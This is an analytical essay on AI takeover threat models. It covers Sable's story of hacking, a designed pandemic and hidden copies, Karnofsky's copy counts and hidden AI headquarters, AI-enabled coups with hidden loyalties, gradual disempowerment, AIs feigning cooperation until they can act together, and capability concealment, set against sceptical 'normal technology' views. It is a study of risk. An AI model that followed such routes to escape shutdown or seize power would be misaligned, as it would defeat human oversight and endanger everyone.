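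### How much the story proves about technology

The story describes a takeover from start to finish without giving the AI a general ability to place atoms. This rebuts the criticism that every such account secretly relies on nanotechnology. But Sable succeeds at each step because it was written to, so the plot's consistency isn't evidence of how likely such a takeover is.

Sable's win also depends on some technological advantage. Nobody today could design the disease in the story, and Sable-mini's treatments are also beyond current medicine. Sable's hacking is better than the defences of a leading AI company. If we removed the biology and kept everything else, Sable would have money, helpers and hidden copies of itself, but no emergency that made the world hand over its computers. Yudkowsky and Soares could no doubt write a different route to the same result, but they would need something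 to replace that emergency. The story therefore illustrates winning with a technological edge that is less than overwhelming.

I think this description holds, though only narrowly. A sceptic could call it too generous, because a disease that only its maker can treat comes close to a weapon without a defence, but nine-tenths of humanity survives the first six months, and people keep control of their factories and armies. If an AI with no plan for what came next had released the same disease, the disease would have killed the workers who kept that AI's computers running. Sable gains from it because it has already placed itself where people will turn for help.

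Sable also wins most of its contest before it becomes a superintelligence, although Yudkowsky and Soares use the story to support a claim about what a superintelligence could do. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) interprets the story as suggesting that even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would defeat us, because it could copy itself, think faster and work without breaks. That description understates Sable's abilities. Sable can think with 200,000 processors as a single mind and build a specialist that is better at biology than it is. A single genius with ordinary equipment would have a much harder time.

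### Why the authors chose a slow story with one leading AI

In the supplement's *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose the scenario because it is "plausible and easy to write". They set it close to the present because that made it easier to write, not because they are confident that superintelligence will arrive soon. They expect the real future to contain strange details that readers would reject in a story, so they consider their version more plausible than reality and therefore less realistic.

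Yudkowsky and Soares also wanted the events to be slow enough to follow. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* describes a faster version in which Galvanic tells Sable to improve itself as much as possible. The plot could then have jumped from the opening of Chapter 7 to the technology of Chapter 9. They find this entirely plausible but thought readers would not. The slow version is more useful for judging whether an AI needs overwhelming technology, because in the fast version Sable would have it almost from the start.

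*Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* gives realism as one of two reasons for the single leader. AlphaGo, the first AI to beat a professional player of the board game Go without a handicap, had almost no equals when it appeared, and the same was true of ChatGPT. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that a small difference between two systems can have very large effects, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 0.98 new ones on average, the reaction shrinks to about 13 per cent of its starting size after a hundred generations, whereas at 1.02 it grows about sevenfold.

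The other reason is convenience, since a story about several AIs would need a lot of detail about their politics. Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument doesn't require one AI to be far ahead, because a group of AIs could carry out the same kind of plan. They also sketch an opening without any breakthrough, in which AIs slowly take on more of the economy, people patch each problem as it comes, and on an ordinary day the AIs pass the point where they could cut humans out if they worked together.

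The book doesn't present Sable's path as a forecast. *Resources for Part II* says that a story built from individually plausible choices soon becomes very unlikely as a whole, but its ending may still be predictable if many other paths lead there. Suppose a takeover has eight stages and the AI has one method for each, with an 80 per cent chance of success. It would complete all eight about 17 per cent of the time. With three independent methods at every stage, each with the same chance of success, the figure would rise to about 94 per cent.

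These numbers are only an illustration, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. If Sable's first attempt at theft fails and someone notices, its second and third attempts and all the later stages become harder. Having many options therefore helps Sable only if its failures go unnoticed.

Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case on the general arguments in Part I of the book and use the story to tie them together. They invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story. They say the optimistic stories they have seen tend to make the AI unrealistically powerless or unrealistically easy to align, meaning to give the aims its makers intended. This is a reasonable way to defend a piece of fiction, but Sable's success does not add support for Part I, since the story assumes what Part I argues.

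### What reviewers object to

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025), calls the parallel scaling technique a "deus ex machina". He doesn't find it especially implausible, but he objects that it turns a story about many AIs improving over years into one where a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous, which is where Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with more moderate researchers. If Yudkowsky and Soares think such a jump is likely, he argues, they should spend more time justifying it.

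Their reply about the single leader answers this objection only in part. They say the jump is their best guess and that the argument holds without it, but the book does not describe a scenario without the jump. AI in Context made its retelling closer to current systems. In its version, Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, and AI in Context says that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough. This version avoids Alexander's objection but relies more on another assumption, that separate copies on different companies' networks will stay loyal to one plan for years. A single copy that warned its users could ruin the plan.

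Alexander also finds the plot needlessly dramatic. He prefers *AI 2027*, a scenario by a team he worked with, in which an AI becomes misaligned during testing, gets released as usual and gradually receives control of the economy because that makes business sense. He expects people to hand over power in this way. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have Sable take it through hacking and disease because they are still answering critics from around 2005 who thought people would never give an AI so much power.

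This objection makes takeover look easier. If Alexander is right, an AI might not need the disease, and the story would rely on a smaller technological edge. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this without changing their conclusion, and their alternative opening with the ordinary Tuesday is already close to it.

80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the page that accompanies the video, collects sources on how realistic the story is. They cover AIs that recognise tests, resist shutdown or pretend to share their trainers' aims, and the risk that language models could help someone make a biological weapon. Most of this concerns the first night at Galvanic. None of the sources covers a whole society coming to depend on a hostile AI, which is the stage at which Sable wins.

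### The Riemann hypothesis in the story and in 2026

The Riemann hypothesis implies that the count of prime numbers up to any large number stays very close to a smooth estimate. It remained unproved for more than 150 years. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the model was unreleased and its explanation ran to more than 250,000 pages.

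The proof is a 17-million-line library in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separate programs had checked the proof itself.

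The mathematical ability that Yudkowsky and Soares gave Sable in 2025 existed about a year later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that forecasters had expected a proof in 2035, and in July 2026 had still put it in the 2040s. The match isn't exact, because Sable could have proved the hypothesis alone in one night, whereas Alpöge supplied the starting idea and his timeline of advances runs from 6 October to 16 November. He says Claude far outpaced him near the end.

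Claude also produced the proof and helped its human partner publish it, which is the opposite of what Sable does. In August 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude tried the problem, failed, and improved a related result instead. Claude offered to write up that result and recommended that a human expert check it. There is no evidence that Claude was hiding anything. From the outside, the episode looks a little like Sable solving the lesser problems and leaving the famous one alone, but an honest failure explains it just as well.

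Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, finds Claude's behaviour encouraging. He argues that superhuman research arrived before AIs had broad independence in the real world, which gives people a chance to use them for safety research. But he doubts that Alpöge would have noticed if Claude had said the problem was beyond it. Given the forecasts, most people would have believed such an answer. Mowshowitz describes Claude giving a similar effort a 0.05 per cent chance of success within forty days, so an AI can badly underrate itself without intending to deceive. One proof that an AI shared is therefore weak evidence of how often AIs might conceal what they can do.

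Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, sees the proof as a long-expected warning sign. He thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitively test, including improving AI. That would matter for the early part of Sable's story, where a more capable mind appears almost overnight. It matters less for the later part, where Sable has to deceive Galvanic and predict how governments will respond to a pandemic. A proof checker gives a clear answer to every attempt, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Sable has no such checker for these later tasks, and one failed theft could have revealed it while people were still able to shut it down.

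## Takeover by numbers, money or gradual dependence

Sable thinks as one mind across thousands of chips and designs a disease that nobody else could have made. Several researchers think AIs could gain control with much less. Some point to the large number of AIs that could run at once. Others think an AI could buy control or take over institutions that already have it, or that people could lose control gradually without any attack.

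### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs of merely human ability could defeat humanity because there would be so many of them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes for the sake of argument that AIs want to overthrow humanity and will work together to do it, and leaves their reasons for other essays.

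Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. If training takes *C* arithmetic operations, and one copy needs *r* operations per second to work at human speed, the same amount of computing could supply *C*/*r* seconds of work. Karnofsky assumes that *C* is 10³⁰ and *r* is 10¹⁴, which gives

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years.

The AI's developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces. Because the copies would not sleep, together they would work as many hours as 1.3 billion people with forty-hour weeks, or about 4.2 times as many hours per copy as per person. Karnofsky treats this as a starting point, since the copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run on less hardware.

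### How the numbers look in 2026

Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain and other biological comparisons to estimate how much computing a transformative AI would need. His figure for training is ten times her central estimate of the computing available in 2036, and his figure for the computing needed to run each copy is a tenth of her central estimate. Her central figures for both would give only about 3 million copies. But Karnofsky chose numbers that fit an early arrival. Cotra's central estimate of the computing required for training is much higher than his, so an AI that arrived later would start with more copies.

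Training runs are still far smaller than the 10³⁰ operations Karnofsky assumed. The largest listed by Our World in Data, which uses estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure, although many of the newest leading models have no estimate. Anthropic has put most of its frontier models at no more than 10²⁶ operations, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter there notes that its strongest models could still have used more. The computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If that continued from GPT-6 Astra, a training run would reach 10³⁰ operations in mid-2031, five years earlier than in Karnofsky's example.

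Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power needed to run an AI looks reasonable, or even cautious. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, estimates that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion operations to produce one token, a word or piece of a word. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. To keep pace with a person, it would therefore need 2.8 × 10¹² to 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and Karnofsky's figure is near the top of that range.

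| Training run | Operations in training | Operations per second for one copy | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's example | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| GPT-6 Astra, at Karnofsky's running cost | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 300,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, if it cost as much to run as GPT-5 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10¹² to 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 180,000 to 11 million |
| A model at the level Anthropic gave | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 32,000 |

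These counts are somewhat high, because chips usually perform fewer useful operations per second when running a model than when training one. Even by these counts, the computing power used for a 2026 training run could not run hundreds of millions of copies for a year.

AI companies, however, now have much more computing power than one training run uses. Epoch AI estimated that the chips OpenAI used to run models in late 2025 could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. In a year, they could do nearly four times the computing that went into GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's central estimate was that these chips could do the work of 7 million people on the tasks AI could already perform, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to around 300 million. Karnofsky's figure for running an AI would give about half the central estimate. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put OpenAI's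 whole stock at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip), about three and a half times the number in the earlier estimate. If OpenAI used all of them to run models, the central estimate would rise to about 25 million people.

The world total is closer to what Karnofsky imagined. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI chips manufacturers could make with the high-bandwidth memory shipped from 2025 to 2027, because that memory limits chip production. It then multiplies by the number of agents each chip could run. The resulting range, which Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives as 33 to 171 million agents running at once, assumes today's most capable models. A cheaper Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, would allow about 1.9 billion. Some of the chips may come into use late because companies also have to build data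 centres for them.

Karnofsky's population could therefore exist years before 2036, but it would be spread across many owners. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. To act as one force, the AIs would have to cooperate across rival companies, or one AI would have to copy itself onto other people's machines.

The first human-level AIs might be very expensive to run, but that would probably delay a huge population of AIs by a few years at most. OpenAI's o3 model cost around $3,000 per task at its highest setting, and nobody could run hundreds of millions of copies at that price. But Epoch finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a $3,000 task would cost about $18 two years later.

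It is harder to know how useful the copies would be. Li and Bye compare hours of work but note that the quality varies. Epoch's economist Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers might make only limited progress if nobody knew how to divide their work and combine the results. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response to Karnofsky on the EA Forum, doubts that people could manage hundreds of millions of new workers appearing within a year, or that many industries could use them. Its author still thinks a takeover is plausible and wouldn't depend much on such large numbers.

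### From many copies to a safe base

People could switch off the servers of an AI population that openly rebelled. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would need an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run computers and factories without interference. Human allies might buy the property and rent the servers, so that everything would legally belong to people. The AIs might also stay on a company's machines and fake evidence that they were doing their jobs. Once they had a base, they could expand it until attacking them looked too dangerous, as some small countries deter larger ones.

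Using fewer AIs would not necessarily prevent this. Karnofsky cites the researcher Carl Shulman, who compares unused computing power to dry tinder waiting for a spark. A single AI that broke into enough servers could make a few copies of itself, earn money, and rent more computers through human allies. From outside, the operation might look like an investment firm running trading software.

He also considers whether AIs run by different companies would keep one another in check. He replies that the number of companies would not matter if the AIs all wanted something different from what humans want and were willing to cooperate. This follows, but it depends heavily on that assumption. Hundreds of millions of AIs with different loyalties would be a very large workforce, and some would report the others. In a comment on the essay, Karnofsky says only that AIs trained in very similar ways have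 a reasonably high chance of sharing many goals.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but compares an AI takeover to a revolution, in which people can quickly go from peace to fighting once they see a chance of success. One reader objected that revolutions divide a population, while nearly everyone would have a reason to oppose the AIs. That common interest would help only if people recognised the danger while they could still shut down the main data centres.

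His AIs might also develop biological weapons or build military robots at their headquarters. So the argument doesn't require superintelligence, but it still requires some new technology.

### One dangerous ability might be enough

An AI could also take over without superintelligence if it had what Sotala calls crucial capabilities, such as hacking or social manipulation. Sotala uses this concept to answer critics who say that superintelligence is a confused idea because intelligence has many dimensions. An AI doesn't have to lead on all of them if leading on one or two gives it what it needs.

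An AI would not need unusual abilities to cause enormous damage. A person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had authority over a nuclear arsenal, so an AI's position can matter as much as its skill. Sotala lists reasons why people might give an AI freedom to act. They might want profits or fear losing to competitors, believe that the AI is safe or deserves freedom, or be desperate, for example because they are dying. Criminals might also release one deliberately.

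Some capabilities are much better for destroying than for governing. Skill at making pathogens, for example, would not make the survivors obey. Hacking can win control of machines, though usually only until someone disconnects them. Social manipulation is the most promising ability for an AI that wants lasting control, because the AI can use it to persuade people to supply the money, equipment and authority it lacks.

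AIs with crucial capabilities could also cause several disasters without taking over. In what Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many weak systems attack early because they fear stronger rivals, and society contains them only after they have done catastrophic damage.

### Buying control with known technology

A thought experiment from 2023, which its author ran as a series of polls on Twitter, keeps the superintelligence but takes away its inventions. The AI may not improve its own design, and it has no nanotechnology, synthetic biology, new chips or mind control. It is loose on the internet, much faster and smarter than people, and able to copy itself onto any computers it can get. It then follows a plan that a person could easily understand:

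1. Make money and gather other resources.
2. Pay or persuade people to work for it.
3. Use them to get things done in the physical world.
4. Prevent any other superintelligence from appearing.
5. Build up more power, surviving any attempt to shut it down.
6. Put its own people in charge, automate the infrastructure it needs, and then do what it wants, including killing everyone.

The author thinks the AI wins. People have often gained enough power to try to seize a country, and a fair number have succeeded, even though each could be in only one place and think at one speed. Thousands of copies of the same AI boss could supervise an organisation of paid humans far more closely than one person could.

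Discovering the AI might not stop it either. The author expects some people to demand a shutdown while others, including companies that profit from the AI, argue against it. Even if everyone agreed to shut it down, they would have to find every computer running a copy.

Most respondents were less convinced. Only 34 per cent thought the AI was likely to succeed overall, and 49 per cent thought it was not. Asked about preventing rivals, 44 per cent expected it to succeed and 49 per cent expected it to fail. The respondents were self-selected readers on one social network, so the percentages are weak evidence of what would really happen. But many of their doubts concerned preventing rivals, the step the author also considers decisive. Other superintelligences could fight back, and the author accepts that this would make it a different contest.

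The experiment includes no method for that step, and respondents have to assume that the AI has managed it. The experiment is a reasonable argument that a superintelligence without rivals would not need new weapons, but it is much less informative about whether an AI could reach that position with money and hired help alone.

An AI would also find it harder to keep money than to earn it. Li and Bye calculate that if the revenues of leading AI developers keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. AIs will have done much of the work, but the developers will own the revenue. To control that money, an AI would have to divert it secretly or gain influence over the people who spend it.

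### Taking over institutions from inside

If people gave an AI a position of authority, it might not need to buy power. In one of Sotala's scenarios, an AI's only official role is to advise a large technology company. Its advice has never been wrong, so no manager will risk their job by ignoring it. The company grows, the advice becomes more questionable, and code that few people understand quietly sabotages competing AI projects. The AI is effectively in charge even though nobody has released it.

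In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a small group could use AI in a similar way. A leader who wants to seize a country has always needed other people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak plans, and workers can strike. If AIs do these jobs, a would-be dictator may no longer need anyone's cooperation.

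They identify three main dangers. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AIs loyal only to that person. Someone could train an AI to have a hidden loyalty, which it could pass on to later models it helps build. A few people could keep the best AI systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, hack opponents or design weapons.

In the first two cases, plotters could take control of existing forces instead of acquiring better weapons. If an army relied on robots that obeyed a single commander, or secretly obeyed someone else, the plotters could use weapons the state had already bought. They might need only a small force, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of the fight.

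Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are mainly concerned with human plotters, but an AI with aims of its own could also exploit a state's dependence on AI. If AIs staffed the army, the police and the ministries, they could take power without defeating the state, because it would already rely on them to carry out its orders. AIs secretly loyal to other AIs could be as dangerous as AIs secretly loyal to a general.

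This route depends on how people introduce AI into government. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AIs refuse to help with coups, that independent teams check models for hidden loyalties, and that no small group has sole access to the most capable systems. Armies could also buy robots from several suppliers, so that one compromised model could not control them all. An AI that took over a major power in a coup would still face other governments, some with nuclear weapons.

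### Losing control gradually

People can lose control gradually, without anyone planning a coup. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a post by Sotala that draws on his work with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, lists a gradual shift of power as a route to a decisive advantage, separate from any sudden jump in ability. Employers automate a job when a machine can do it more cheaply or better. As they do, the work left for people increasingly requires flexibility, which increases the reward for building more general AI.

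Some of this delegation has begun. In a 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor. This is still far from handing over control, and most of these workers could presumably take the work back immediately.

Paul Christiano, who had doubted in 2014 that a small group could outproduce the world, described two versions of the gradual route in his 2019 post *What failure looks like*. In the first, AI makes people much better at pursuing what they can measure. A police force reduces reported crime rather than actual crime, and a company raises its profits on paper. These measures once tracked what people wanted, but they stop doing so under powerful optimisation. The systems become too complicated for people to correct, and human reasoning gradually loses its influence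 over the future.

In Christiano's second version, training produces some AIs that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well because doing so gains them more influence. Later, a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster puts society under strain, and many automated systems fail or stop cooperating at about the same time. By then, people depend on these systems too heavily to recover. No single AI has to outproduce the rest of the world, because the AIs already run much of its economy.

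In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. Decisive risks come from an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. Accumulative risks come from many smaller harms, including manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of trust. These harms weaken institutions and make one another worse, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Such a collapse could be an existential catastrophe without being a takeover, since it might leave nobody in control, human or AI.

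Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues gave the fullest account of how gradual dependence on AI could cost people their power in *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AIs can replace people in all these roles, institutions lose much of their reason to respond to human wishes, even if elections and property rights remain.

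Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison, because their governments depend less on taxes from their citizens and often answer to them less. With AI, the problems could also spread from one area to another. Companies that earned most of their money from AI labour could lobby for laws that suited them, and AI-made media could make those laws seem natural. The scenario Kulveit and his co-authors describe does not require any AI to plot against humanity. Each system could do roughly what its owner asked, and the combined result could still be something almost nobody wanted.

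### Is it a takeover if people could reverse it?

Gradual loss of control becomes a takeover once people want control back and cannot get it, even if no AI intended this outcome. It would not count as an AI takeover if a few owners still directed the AIs, because most of humanity would have lost power to other humans.

The main objection is that people would notice and reverse the process. They would still own the AIs, write the laws and supply the electricity. A slow change, unlike a sudden attack, would also give them years to learn from mistakes. If the AIs did what their owners asked, people could ask them for warnings and for help in regaining control.

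This objection is strong for individual uses of AI. A hospital can stop using a bad diagnostic system, and a city can return to human traffic planners. The objection is weaker when everyone has to reverse course together. Suppose economies run by AI grew 30 per cent a year, while a country that went back to human labour grew 2 per cent. That country's economy would halve relative to the others in less than three years. Its government might prefer everybody to use less AI and still refuse to go first.

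Dependence on AI also becomes harder to reverse as people lose the skills and organisations they would need to do the work themselves. A country could probably stop using AI to write government reports within a week. But if AIs ran its power grid, food deliveries and hospitals, and few people remembered how to do that work, switching the AIs off could kill many of its citizens. Legally owning the AIs would be of little use if the owners couldn't switch them off without causing such harm. People can reduce this danger by keeping trained staff and manual controls for essential services, but those cost money every year and seem wasteful while the AIs work well.

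How long people could change course also depends on whether the AIs resist. In the slow alternative to Sable's story in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, any AIs that wanted control would have a reason to accept each correction until they could succeed together. People could therefore reverse many small handovers without trouble and still be unable to reverse the next one.

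## The case that intelligence alone does not give control

An AI that wanted control would have to turn its intelligence into power over people and things. Some researchers doubt that this would be easy, though most of them don't deny that AI will become extremely capable. They argue that power comes largely from tools, institutions and other people's cooperation, which people can withhold from an AI however clever it is.

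### Davis's elephant and mouse

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made this objection in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans enormous power over other animals, so a further increase might give an AI similar power over humans. Davis replied that much larger increases had come before humans appeared and had brought no such power. An elephant's brain is thousands of times heavier than a mouse's, but elephants do not rule over mice. A superintelligence might likewise far surpass us in intelligence without ruling over us.

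If Davis is right, power does not rise steadily with intelligence. It may have jumped once, when our ancestors crossed some threshold, and may not jump again. Readers of *Superintelligence 8* discussed what the threshold was. One asked why credit should go to general intelligence instead of better ways of storing and passing on information. Another pointed out that people 20,000 years ago could do very little compared with us, and that changes in intelligence since then cannot explain the difference. A third replied that early humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

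If people owe their power to accumulated culture, a brilliant mind without it would be fairly weak. But current AI models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with much of the knowledge that people took thousands of years to work out. They still lack the farms, factories and armies that people built with it.

Davis also doubted that speeding up a human-level machine would make it superintelligent, because speed only saves time. A machine running at a tenth of the speed can do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* answers that saving time is the ability Bostrom worried about. A mind a million times faster than ours would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day, and it would not have to wait for its opponents to catch up.

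How much time it saved would depend on how much of the work was thinking. Suppose a project needs *A* years of thought and *B* years of building, testing and waiting. A mind *k* times faster than ours would finish in

*T* = *A*/*k* + *B* years.

If a ten-year project consists of six years of thought and four of everything else, thinking a million times faster would cut it to just over four years, making the project only about two and a half times faster. MIRI accepts that a discovery requiring a huge new particle accelerator would be limited in this way, and that the AI would then be easier to monitor. An AI would presumably look for plans that involve little waiting, and breaking into computers involves much less waiting than developing a new kind of factory.

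MIRI also complains that Davis overstated Bostrom's claim. Davis described an AI with "virtual omnipotence" that could easily outsmart eight billion people working together. MIRI replies that humans are far from omnipotent and still have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees. This is a fair correction, but it shows only that an AI could win without unlimited power, not that it would. The comparison is also imperfect, because chimpanzees never had the chance to inspect, train or switch off the first humans.

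Davis wanted people to use that chance by running power grids and nuclear weapons with conventional programs whose behaviour they understand very well. He also wanted every robot that might try to preserve itself to contain a device, out of its reach, that cuts the power on a signal. This could work for a single robot, but it would not stop a program that had copied itself onto other people's computers. Davis accepted that something can always go wrong and did not object to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence. He thought advanced AI could be dangerous, but he did not think its intelligence would guarantee it control.

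### Power as something people can withhold

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed a much broader version of this view in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

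Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to knowledge and technology, which includes AI. They therefore compare an AI with people who are using AI, and see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent than those people. This comparison assumes that the AI helping people is on their side. If their assistants were copies of the AI they were trying to stop, people could be worse off with the help than without it.

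Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their account, people lose control in two steps. Greater capability gives an AI more power, and it then acts against people. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to give the AI safe aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

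Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's methods for controlling AI come from existing engineering. In computer security, the principle of "least privilege" means giving each user or program only the access its task requires. Engineers also build circuit breakers that stop a system when a measurement passes a safe limit, and they can make important actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to review every decision, because that person would soon start approving everything, or a less careful competitor would drop the check. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI.

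They also expect organisations to test AI on minor jobs before trusting it with major ones. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run anything important.

Testing would catch a system that misunderstood its instructions, but one that understood the test could behave well until it had a job that served its own goals. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can inspect a system's internals, which an attacker's victims usually can't do, and that better AI helps developers detect deception. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, disputes that control would be enough without alignment.

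#### The slow spread of new technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, even if research goes much faster. The AI AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through similar practice and correction, but they took more than twenty years because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. Factories had electricity for nearly forty years before it clearly raised productivity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

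If people adopt AI this slowly in important jobs, they will have time to notice problems. But slow adoption doesn't rule out the gradual routes to takeover, because people could become dependent on AI over thirty years as well as over three. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to conclude that AI resembles earlier technologies because its effects arrive gradually. Effects that are gradual at first might later speed up.

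The essay also has a large gap on takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI because it involves secret capabilities and needs a separate analysis. But better technology turns into power most directly in armed forces, and the coup scenarios depend on them. Even if the argument is right about hospitals and law firms, it may not apply to an army that buys autonomous weapons because its rivals have them.

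### Possible ceilings on forecasting and persuasion

Much of the fear of a scheming AI rests on its ability to foresee events and influence people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think much of the error in both tasks is irreducible because the outcomes are partly random, and that skilled people already perform close to the limit of what is possible.

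A common measure of forecasting shows what irreducible error means. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is *p* and someone forecasts *f*, their expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

Suppose a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning, given everything that anyone could find out. A perfect forecaster would have an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better, and a person who said 60 per cent would average 0.22. Greater intelligence could improve that person's score by only 0.01.

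However, the limit depends on what the forecaster knows. An AI that had read the campaigns' private messages might correctly put the chance at 95 per cent, giving it an expected score of about 0.05. It might also be able to change the result. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, starts a pandemic, so it doesn't have to predict when one will begin. A limit on forecasting from public information would make long plans less reliable, but it would do less to stop an AI that could steal information or cause the events it needed.

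The prediction about persuasion has a similar gap. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise earlier tests in which people either lost nothing by changing their minds or gave up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without much persuasion. They are right that such tests tell us little about whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. But an AI could get a lot of help without asking anybody to act against their interests. Someone who accepts a well-paid job from what seems to be an ordinary company is acting in their own interests as far as they know, and so are most of Sable's helpers. If deceived workers count as acting against their interests, then human fraudsters already achieve this kind of persuasion.

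Narayanan and Kapoor base their claim that people are near the limit on human performance. They accept that machines far surpassed people at chess, where fast calculation matters a great deal, but expect few important tasks to be like that. Gaining control of a society would involve both kinds of task. An AI could find software flaws very quickly, but any mind might remain uncertain about how a frightened government will react.

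### What the normal-technology view concedes in 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleague Rishi Bommasani announce a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They also say existing institutions need serious reform. These views don't fit their reputation for thinking AI is overhyped.

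The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2025 essay already accepted that capabilities would keep growing and that AI could transform society. Kapoor and colleagues still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They reject the view that a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles, which they call technological determinism. They now describe alignment as one of a broad set of defences, of which they consider resilience, society's capacity to absorb shocks and keep working, the most neglected.

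Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example of an obstacle. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and the risk to patients. The researchers want to make trials faster while keeping them safe.

Obstacles such as regulatory approval and protections for test subjects mostly slow those who follow the rules. An AI that meant to harm people would ignore both, though it would face other delays, since it would have to test things in secret and could not easily ask experts for help. The long history of slow adoption mainly covers people who were trying to use a technology well, so it is weaker evidence about an attacker.

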